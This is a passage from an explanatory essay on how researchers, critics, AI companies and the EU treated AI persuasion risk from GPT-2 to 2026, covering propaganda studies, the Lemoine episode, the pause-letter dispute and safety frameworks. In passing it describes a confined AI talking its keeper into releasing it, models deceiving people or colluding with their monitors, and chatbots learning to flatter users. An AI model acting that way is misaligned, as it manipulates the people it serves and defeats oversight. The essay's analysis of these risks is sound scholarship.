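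Companies could do this because they can tell their employees what not to publish, while universities mostly can't, and academics make their careers by publishing. Shevlane also found that OpenAI's approach failed partly because it gave so few researchers access, which pushed others into building copies.

OpenAI removed that problem with GPT-3, which people could use through an online service from June 2020 but could not download. OpenAI could read what went in and came out, approve applications before launch and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Academics could study the model without being able to leak it. GPT-3 was also more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and the cost of training made copying much slower. The service departed further from open publication than any other change that followed the GPT-2 dispute, but it was also a way to make money. Shevlane reports that it began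 as an internal research tool, and that staff then saw its value as a product and as a way to please Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion. The interviews do not show how much of the change OpenAI would have made for commercial reasons alone.

More broadly, Shevlane claims that laboratories tended to start from what they could control and then emphasise the risks that matched it. OpenAI could control when it released a model, and GPT-2's clear lead was in producing fake text, so the debate was about fake text. People hardly discussed using such models to monitor what citizens write, because rival models that anyone could download were already nearly as good at that. Shevlane was an insider. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began within Bostrom's institute, received money from an effective altruist fund, and joined Google's DeepMind before he submitted the final version.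 But he reports the critics' views at length, and his explanation doesn't flatter the laboratories.

### Specialists test the propaganda claim

In October 2020, a month before Kokotajlo's post, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues published *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*. They came from Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and two of them, Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had worked on the 2018 report. They used the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to protect how it produces, shares and judges reliable information.

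Seger and colleagues examined what happens when a society has to act together in a crisis, such as a pandemic. People receive more information than they can pay attention to, some sources mislead them deliberately or by mistake, closed communities reject corrections from outside, and it becomes harder to judge whom to trust. AI could worsen each of these problems, but it did not start any of them. The report's argument resembles Kokotajlo's claim that worse public reasoning makes every other problem harder to solve. Because the report relied on workshops and imagined crises, it could show how a failure might unfold, but not how likely one was or how much AI would contribute.

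Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran a more direct test. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova gave GPT-3 six tasks that a propagandist might want done. The tasks were to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial; expand a headline into a full story; rewrite a news article with a different slant; invent conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon; write messages to divide people by race or religion; and change readers' minds about a policy.

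*Truth, Lies, and Automation* found that GPT-3 wrote short messages well with little help, but that longer stories and rewritten articles needed additional training or a person to guide and edit the results. It concluded that the main threat was an operator working with the model, directing it and discarding its failures.

For the last task, they surveyed Americans about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. Some respondents first read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. Those who read arguments against sanctions were about twice as likely to oppose sanctions as the control group.

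That is a large effect, and it was some of the first direct evidence that a language model could change political opinions. It is weaker evidence about real propaganda campaigns, where effects can fade and opponents can respond. Many Americans probably had no firm opinion about sanctions on China before the survey. The survey also did not show that GPT-3 was better than a human writer, which would matter to a propagandist deciding whether to replace staff. Buchanan and colleagues considered distribution more important than writing. An operator still needs accounts that look real and an audience that sees the posts, so they advised platforms to concentrate on finding fake accounts rather than recognising machine-written text.

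Buchanan and Lohn were cybersecurity specialists rather than forum writers, but their centre had opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, who had co-written the 2018 report while at Open Philanthropy, helped to set it up. The funding doesn't make their results wrong, but it means that they didn't discover the problem independently. Kreps, Zellers and the Middlebury researchers have a better claim to have done so, since they came to it from political science, language research and the study of extremism, although OpenAI's announcement had prompted much of their work.

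The two groups came together in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which Josh Goldstein and colleagues published in January 2023 after a workshop of 30 specialists in October 2021. Its authors included staff from Georgetown, OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism. Another author was Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who already knew about propaganda from analysing the Russian campaign of 2016 for the United States Senate.

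Goldstein and colleagues asked how language models would change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what they write. They expected cheaper writing to let more groups take part, including firms that sell propaganda. Operators could try tactics that had been too expensive, such as personal conversations with individual targets. Their messages would vary more and contain fewer of the linguistic mistakes and repeated phrases that investigators had used to catch earlier campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues looked for countermeasures at four points: when developers build a model, when people gain access to it, when messages spread, and when readers form beliefs. They found no single remedy. Restricting access, for instance, does nothing once people can download a comparable model for free, as OpenAI had learned in 2019.

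The researchers were forecasting from very few real cases, because companies did not regularly publish accounts of influence operations that used language models until 2024. ChatGPT had been public for six weeks when the report came out.

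## The public dispute after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether LaMDA, its conversational language model, used discriminatory language. Lemoine talked to it at length and became convinced that it was sentient. Burtell and Woodside recount in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that his supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and that Lemoine went public. Google fired him that July.

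Nobody at Google had intended LaMDA to persuade anyone, and Lemoine's own questions contributed to the result. In the transcript he published, he told the model he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue a conversation plausibly will often agree with such a suggestion. The episode therefore resembles ELIZA more than the AI-box experiment. It is also a single case, and other Google employees used the model without reaching his conclusion. But Lemoine was convinced even though he was a software engineer examining the model as part of his job.

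Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote in the Guardian that human-like programs abuse our empathy. She was already a prominent critic of the AI industry, and she soon began criticizing people who warned about superintelligence too.

### The pause letter and other warnings

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it, including Elon Musk.

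The first of the letter's four questions is whether we should "let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth". The others concern the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and the loss of control of our civilisation. The letter doesn't explain how the propaganda would do harm, and the pause would not have stopped it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), companies could keep offering the systems they had already released, so a propagandist could have kept using GPT-4. Two of the letter's other proposals were more relevant: watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, and well-funded institutions to cope with disruption to democracy.

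Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian, signed the letter, but he came to the subject through his own work on the shared stories that hold societies together. In an essay for The Economist that April, he argued that laws, money and religions are all made of language, so a machine that masters language can affect all of them. He worried more about intimacy than about fake news, because chatbots could befriend people and use the friendship to change their opinions. Lemoine was one of his examples. Harari thought the engineer was probably wrong that the chatbot was sentient, but found it remarkable that he had risked a well-paid job for its sake. Barnes had made much the same argument about AI companions in 2021.

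The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had written about minds and machines for decades, was harsher still in The Atlantic in May. He called programs that pass for human "counterfeit people" and the most dangerous artefacts in history. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens, and that whoever controlled such programs could exploit citizens' fears until they accepted their own subjugation. He wanted the law to punish anyone who made or passed on these programs as it punishes those who make or pass on counterfeit money.

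Harari also wanted a law requiring AIs to disclose that they are AIs. Disclosure would stop impersonation, but it may do less about persuasion. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article swayed people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Warning participants beforehand about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's effect. Correcting the content afterwards reduced the effect, and only the warning and the correction together eliminated it.

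### The case in academic form

Burtell and Woodside, both at Yale University, posted their paper a week before the pause letter. They thanked several AI safety researchers for comments, so the paper was not an outsider's work. But they organised their argument around questions that psychologists had studied since the 1950s: who is speaking, what they say, who is listening and how long the effect lasts.

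They gave several reasons why an AI might persuade better than a person. Like Dai, they noted that it can choose the most convincing of many drafts. It doesn't tire, it has no reputation to lose, and it can check in with someone as often as is useful, whereas a doctor might see the same patient twice a year. It can also play a role, such as a therapist, and benefit from the trust people have in real therapists.

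Burtell and Woodside also gave reasons why AI might be less persuasive than people. An AI has no body language and no experience of its own, so it would be reviewing a restaurant without ever having tasted food. People may distrust a new technology or the company behind it, and they may feel less pressure to conform to a machine's opinion than to that of a group of neighbours. Burtell and Woodside could not say which set of reasons would prove stronger. Speech and video have since reduced the disadvantage of having no body, but whether people feel less pressure to conform to a machine is harder to settle by argument.

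Their examples are clearer evidence that people will talk to machines, and sometimes cooperate with them, than that machines can persuade people. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft in Asia, averaged 23 exchanges per session according to its makers, compared with nine in text conversations between people. This measures how long users keep talking, which they can do without changing their opinions. Cicero, a program from Meta, won an online tournament of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private, against 21 people who did not know it was an AI. It had to win allies, but only within a game whose rules and aims it knew.

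Burtell and Woodside connected persuasion to the loss of human control without assuming that an AI wants power. They argued that if machines became more persuasive than 99 per cent of people, human beliefs might start to follow those of the machines. People's opinions would then depend on a few administrators, or on whatever the machines' incentives rewarded, such as beliefs that make someone a more predictable customer. A company has a commercial reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, because users notice them and leave, but much less reason to prevent plausible ones that users can't check.

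They found a weakness in every remedy they considered. A ban on persuasive AI would be hard to define, because almost anything can persuade. They gave the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope that foreigners will think well of Thailand. A narrow truthfulness rule that banned only false statements would allow the accurate but misleading remark about tram injuries, and nobody knew how to enforce a broader rule against misleading people. Advertising law has a similar gap. American regulators ignore boasts such as "the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them from an advertiser. Customers might not discount the same boast from an assistant they had trusted for years.

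### Altman's forecast

Sam Altman, the head of the company that made ChatGPT, gave the best-known version of the warning in a post on 25 October 2023. He wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before" it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, had 3.7 million views.

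Fox News pointed out that Altman did not say what the outcomes might be. He also did not say what he meant by superhuman. He may have meant that machines would persuade better than the best human persuaders, which was a bold but testable forecast, or that they would be nearly irresistible, a far stronger claim for which he gave no argument. In either case, the important part was the order of events. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine acquires social skill in the course of becoming generally superintelligent. Altman expected the social skill to come first, so people would have to deal with it while machines were still no smarter than humans in other respects. Barnes had thought this order plausible but, by her own very rough estimates, less likely than not.

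Altman returned to the subject two years later in a live interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. This worry is closer to Dai's concern, and to what happened to Lemoine, than to the AI-box experiment.

His position made the forecast hard to interpret. He knew more than almost anyone about unreleased models, but he also had a product to sell, which invited the same suspicion of hype that GPT-2 had drawn.

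### Supply, demand and attention

Researchers who study misinformation made the best-supported objection. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They challenged the claims that AI would produce more misinformation, make it better, and tailor it to each reader. They cited the January 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues as one source for such fears.

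They answered the first claim by arguing that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already free and plentiful, but the average internet user sees very few of them. A small group of very active users seeks them out, usually because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. If anyone who wants a false story can already find one, another million will mostly go unread, because AI doesn't increase the amount of attention people have. This directly answers the kind of alarm in Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023), which repeated estimates that AI might soon produce 99 per cent or more of the information on the internet.

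Simon and colleagues observed that propagandists could already make their work look more professional but often chose not to, perhaps because a rough style seems more authentic. Journalists can also use AI to improve their work. Since most people read far more reliable news than misinformation, the researchers calculated that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance in its favor.

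Suppose that 2 per cent of what a typical person reads is misleading. If AI makes the misleading items twice as appealing and does nothing for the rest, their share rises to

(2 × 2) / (2 × 2 + 98) ≈ 3.9 per cent.

Misinformation would have to become 49 times as appealing to make up half of what people read, but it can do harm long before that. If partisans who already seek it out do most of the extra reading, the average hardly moves while a small, politically active group becomes more extreme.

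Simon and colleagues thought the main obstacle to using personalised messages was the cost of distribution, which language models do not reduce. They added that tailoring political messages had shown small and inconsistent effects, and that the models of 2023 knew little about individual users. Buchanan and colleagues had also concluded in 2021 that distribution mattered more than writing, though they took the threat more seriously.

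The argument is strong when applied to a propagandist who has a language model but no audience, and much weaker when applied to the owner of a popular chatbot, who already has an audience and whose users ask questions and supply personal details. In a note, Simon and colleagues mentioned the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but they called this entirely speculative and set it aside. Their paper therefore does not address Barnes's companions and assistants, or the intimacy that worried Harari. They also acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay made the same argument about the 2024 elections and advised readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

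### Are people gullible?

The paper drew on a broader theory that Mercier set out in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argued that humans evolved to be careful about what they accept from others. If believing others had usually harmed listeners, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have died out. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, consider the arguments for it, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. Mercier called this "open vigilance" because people need to be open to good information as well as vigilant against bad.

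Mercier reinterpreted the standard examples of mass persuasion in this light. Nazi radio propaganda worked best in places with a history of antisemitism and could backfire elsewhere. Demagogues tend to say what their audience already thinks. People also hold many false beliefs without acting on them. Large numbers of Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, but almost all of them did nothing, or at most left the restaurant a bad review. One man took a rifle there to free the children, and Mercier argued that anyone who believed the story in the ordinary way would have wanted to do something similar.

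Simon and colleagues explained the alarm by the third-person effect, psychologists' term for people's tendency to assume that others are more easily influenced than they are. New media have repeatedly set off panics based on that assumption. Excessive warnings also do harm if they lead people to distrust accurate news.

Mercier's theory is a serious problem for the claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Yudkowsky inferred from computer security that for any person, some message must exist that would get past their defences. Mercier would answer that human defences evolved against clever speakers with bad intentions, and that people who are in doubt default to keeping their existing views. The AI-box games are evidence against his theory, but they can't outweigh the evidence for it.

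The theory is less reassuring about ordinary chatbots. According to Mercier, people change their minds when they hear good arguments from a source that has proved competent and seems to have no reason to mislead them. The useful everyday assistant that Barnes described would meet those conditions. Such vigilance protects people from strangers who shout slogans, but much less from an adviser who is right on nearly every subject and mistaken, or paid to take a side, on one.

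One persuaded man with a rifle can also do serious harm. Most of Mercier's examples concern how a typical person reacts, which is the right measure for an election. Atypical people matter more when a machine needs only one helper, or when a chatbot talks to millions of people, including a few in crisis.

### Present harms and imagined minds

The criticism from AI ethicists was angrier, and much of it was not about persuasion. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that a language model combines words according to how often they occur together, without any grasp of meaning, and that readers supply the meaning. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over the paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She wrote on Twitter that the letter's writers "say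 the opposite of what we say and cite our paper", the Mail & Guardian reported.

The four answered the letter in a statement that DAIR (2023) published on 31 March. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what the systems can do and attributes harm to machines rather than to the companies that decide to build and sell them. They argued that fear of a future superintelligence makes the public less likely to ask who labelled the training data and for what pay, whose work the companies took, or who is getting rich. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter set out priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

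The two sides were closer on persuasion than this suggests. DAIR's statement listed the explosion of synthetic media as a present harm that endangers the "information ecosystem", and supported watermarking. It also warned that describing chatbots as minds lures people into trusting them uncritically, a claim about persuasion that fits Lemoine's case well. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Bender accepted that people might use language models to spread misinformation and propaganda. The 2021 paper had warned that extremists could fill recruitment forums with machine-written posts. The statement's claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was unfair, since the letter's first question was about propaganda.

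The critics of the letter didn't agree with each other either. Bender and her co-authors thought synthetic media was already damaging public information, while Simon, Altay and Mercier thought such fears were overblown and worried that they would distract from problems such as fake pornography of real women.

The charge that talk of danger serves the companies applies fairly well to Altman's forecast, since a reputation for persuasiveness is unlikely to hurt a company that sells advertising or customer service. Bender was still making the charge in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), where she described such warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". The criticism is a good reason to ask companies for evidence, but it can't show that their claims are false. Claims about persuasion are among the easier ones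 to test. The criticism applies less well to the forum writers, because Dai, Kokotajlo and Barnes were not selling a chatbot.

### Does one fear crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

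*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treated the experimental results as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't prove that, because a reader can worry about two things at once while regulators and foundations still have to divide limited staff and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* makes this distinction and says that the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remains an open question.

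In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who openly sides with AI safety, discussed whether the two fields compete for money and attention. They do if the total is fixed, but alarm about either field's concerns might increase the total and leave even the smaller field with more than before. He cited early evidence that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after the pause letter, though too much else happened that year to identify the cause. Häggström had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethicists.

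More attention to AI persuasion would have satisfied people on both sides of this dispute, though they disagreed about why it mattered. Axios complained that warnings about extinction had drawn attention away from the more imminent danger of misinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords took a similar view and listed disinformation among the near-term risks that apocalyptic fears must not obscure. Kokotajlo and Barnes had treated the same danger as part of existential risk.

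### Criticism of the communities themselves

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, made a broader attack on what they regard as one bundle of overlapping ideologies. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the drive to build AGI descends from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and that AGI's supporters talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" while avoiding accountability. They urge researchers to give up on a machine that does everything and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety.

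In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru explained why the subject had become urgent for her. She had first heard effective altruists call AI the most important problem in the world more than ten years earlier, when most people in her field could ignore them. By 2023 they were funding some of the largest laboratories, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

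This argument is about where the movement came from and whom it serves, so it does not bear on whether chatbots can change people's minds. Yudkowsky's transhumanism may help explain why he was thinking about superintelligence in 2002, but it makes his claim about gatekeepers neither stronger nor weaker.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defends the communities on equally general grounds. Brennan finds the label useful for showing outsiders the assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share, but thinks Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting them all. Many effective altruists, Brennan argues, worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who believed that AI might kill everyone within 30 years would give it priority. The disagreement about AI persuasion is also about facts. Dennett and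 Harari reached alarming conclusions about it without belonging to the movement, and Mercier rejected such conclusions because of evidence about how people respond to what they hear.

### Dismissal by association

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, described another harm from the communities' reputation. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that because predictions of doom sound like science fiction, many "entirely reasonable researchers" he talks to also dismiss risks that sound nothing like it. One of the risks he wanted them to take seriously was addictive content or propaganda tailored to each individual, but he mentioned it only briefly and spent most of the essay on others, such as fraud, surveillance and unemployment. He did not discuss superhuman persuasion.

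Carlini had once been a sceptic. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held to discuss GPT-2, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right that GPT-2 was harmless, but for the wrong reason. The model was harmless only because it wasn't capable enough to do harm, and the people who worried about what later models might do had the better argument.

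He explained the problem by dividing the debate into four groups. Enthusiasts expect AI to become powerful and do good. Sceptics expect it to achieve little. Researchers in "responsible AI" worry about harms such as biased parole decisions, and "doomers" worry about extinction. When the public debate is only about whether AI will kill everyone, the first three groups answer no, each for its own reasons. That leaves only the doomers saying that anyone should be afraid, and the public ignores them.

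This is one researcher's impression of his colleagues, and he didn't say how many had reacted this way. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't contradict it, because they measured how concerned members of the public were after reading headlines, while Carlini was describing experts who judge a claim by the other claims made alongside it. The pause letter shows how that could happen with persuasion. It put propaganda in the same paragraph as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and a reader who found the second idea absurd could easily have dismissed the first as well. The word "persuasion" caused a similar problem inside the field, because it covered both mass-produced fake comments and an AI that could talk people into releasing it from confinement.

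The communities can fairly reply that a claim is no less true because its supporters also believe something strange, and that they would have said nothing for 15 years if they had waited for respectable allies. Carlini did not ask them to stay silent, but to talk to the public about the risks that people were willing to hear about. He also asked sceptics to accept that if models become highly capable, things could go very badly. He thought a sceptic could agree to this without conceding anything, just as he would happily promise to sue the government if the earth turned out to be flat. His advice to begin with near-term harms assumes that AI will improve slowly enough for people to react to those harms first, and he acknowledged that his argument would fail if AI went from capable to superhuman within weeks.

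## How AI companies and governments treated persuasion risk, 2021 to 2026

In the same week that Altman posted his forecast of superhuman persuasion, OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The update listed persuasion among the dangers OpenAI would track, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that copy themselves. The Decoder, a technology news site, took Altman's post as foreshadowing.

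OpenAI now had to decide how persuasive a model could become before the company would refuse to release it. European legislators, who had started earlier, had to decide which kinds of influence to ban.

### OpenAI's four levels

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded persuasion and three other dangers as low, medium, high or critical. It measured persuasion by the kind of human effort a model could replace. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of work, such as a personal conversation with each voter or a highly polished podcast, and that a model could produce any persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost. Brundage and colleagues had made much the same argument about labour in 2018.

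On OpenAI's scale of persuasion risk, a low-level model persuades about as well as a poor article. A medium-level model matches a typical opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-level model matches a "country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not explain, and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-level model could get almost anyone to act on a belief "against their natural interest". OpenAI called persuasion at this level a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

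OpenAI would release a model only if these grades were medium or lower once safeguards were in place. It could keep developing a model graded high, but not one graded critical.

The critical level uses the stronger meaning of superhuman persuasion and is close to what Yudkowsky claimed about gatekeepers. A machine that out-argues every human debater but moves opinions by only a few points would be well above medium and far below critical. It is hard to say whether it would count as high. An experimenter can compare a model's message with a newspaper column more easily than with a national leader's influence, which also depends on an audience, an organisation and luck.

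The scale also mixed up how persuasive a message is with how many people receive it. Suppose a model no better than an average canvasser talks to 20 million voters and changes one vote in 200. That is 100,000 votes, enough to decide some national elections, yet OpenAI would have rated the model medium and released it. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds were speculative. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was very happy that the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds were too high, since a mistake at that level could be fatal.

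OpenAI rated GPT-4o as barely medium risk for persuasion in August 2024, and rated its first reasoning model, o1, as medium the following month. Neither rating prevented a release. Concerns about persuasion did affect one decision in February 2025, when OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The company offered it to ChatGPT users but didn't let outside programmers build it into their own products while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion in the real world. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion risk less than two months later.

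### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify for tracking, a risk must now meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how AI would cause the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the relevant ability closely.
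- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have done the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it.

OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. The slow decline in public reasoning that Kokotajlo described fails at least two of them, because nobody has a good measure of it and it would not kill thousands of people suddenly. He had called it an existential risk factor, and a list of direct and sudden harms will nearly always leave out such indirect dangers. Barnes's worst case is harder to exclude under the criteria. If persuasive AI made an authoritarian government permanent, the harm would be irremediable,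 and giving millions of people personal attention at almost no cost would arguably be new. Nobody can measure this risk well either, but OpenAI created a separate list of "research categories" for risks that needed more study, and it left persuasion off that list too.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would still handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society, and mentions OpenAI's support for technical standards and state laws that help people trace where digital content came from. Labels showing this origin probably help more against impersonation than against persuasion, as the experiments with misleading AI-written articles suggested. The larger change is that none of these measures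 sets a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

The framework kept parts of the older fear under other names. One research category, "undermining safeguards", includes deceiving people and colluding with the models that oversee an AI. Another covers AI that carries out long plans without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". A confined AI that persuaded its keeper to release it would fit both categories.

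In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the removal of persuasion from the framework the big change he was "definitely not okay with", and said that including it had been a strength other laboratories' frameworks lacked. Others in the community had different priorities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review on LessWrong, expressed moderate worry about the new thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks.

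The decision also had critics outside the community. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Etzioni had publicly disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence in 2016, so someone could reject those warnings and still want a company to track persuasion. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told the magazine that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable to leave the matter to OpenAI's terms of service.

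OpenAI's framework still omits persuasion from its tracked categories. In August 2026 OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would change the framework again, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was under way. The reasons for the change were an unreleased model's breach of another company's systems and the hacking ability of a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, assesses the company's newest models under the same three tracked categories.

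### Google adds manipulation and Anthropic waits

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. The framework sets out "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could, without extra precautions, contribute to severe harm. The current edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from 17 April 2026. It was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

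A model reaches Google's manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". OpenAI's old critical level was more extreme, because it required a model to be able to convince almost anyone. Google's threshold is still more demanding than most laboratory tests, because it requires a change in behaviour, so a chatbot that only moves people five points on a survey scale does not meet it. Google gives no number for "substantially" and calls the threshold exploratory.

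Google classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which someone deliberately uses the model to cause harm. This definition covers Kokotajlo's propagandist but leaves out Dai's well-meaning assistant and Barnes's chatbot that learned to flatter because users rewarded it.

Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google must judge that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It may consider whether rival models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If every company follows this reasoning, which is sound for a single release, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. This may happen sooner with persuasion than with weapons because weaker models can already persuade. Version 3.1 also recommends stronger protection against theft for models at this level. It introduces earlier warning levels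 for weapons and for AI that hides what it is doing, but none for manipulation.

A Google representative told Axios that the company tests for the ability with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers record each participant's attitude, then randomly assign the person to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards they measure attitude again and observe behaviour. The comparison shows how well a model manipulates when told to and how often it does so without being told to, so Google's research covers some of the accidental harm that its threshold leaves out.

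Anthropic, the maker of Claude, considered a persuasion threshold but decided to wait, saying in a footnote to its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it recognised the risks of highly persuasive models but did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. The company has relied instead on rules for how Claude is used and how it behaves. Its usage policy forbids influence operations, and the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 instructs the model to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. These rules cover accidental manipulation, which Google's threshold does not. But they work only if training has made the model follow them, whereas a capability threshold is meant to protect people even if that training fails.

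### What the European Union banned

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, eight months before Barnes's post, and Article 5 of the proposal already included a ban on some manipulative systems. The ban changed considerably before the Union adopted the law in June 2024. A system breaks the ban only if it meets every condition in the right-hand column.

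| Condition | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", techniques |
| Aim or result | The system uses them in order to materially distort behaviour | Material distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Target | A person | A person or a group |
| Judgement | No condition | The system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision |
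| Decision | No condition | People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken |
| Harm | Physical or psychological harm to that person or another, actual or likely | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, actual or reasonably likely |

The proposed ban on subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, would hardly have applied to chatbots, because people know when they are reading an argument. Legislators extended the ban to conversation by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. They also removed the need to prove intent, but in return an enforcer now has to show that the system impaired people's judgement and changed a decision.

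A chatbot that tells thousands of residents the accurate but misleading figure about tram injuries is arguably using a deceptive technique, and it may change how some of them vote. But losing a tram line is not clearly a "significant harm", which the act's preamble explains mainly as damage to health and finances. The ban therefore fits a chatbot that talks someone out of their savings better than one that sways a referendum. The act classifies systems designed to influence votes as "high-risk", which makes them legal but subject to extra duties that have not yet taken effect.

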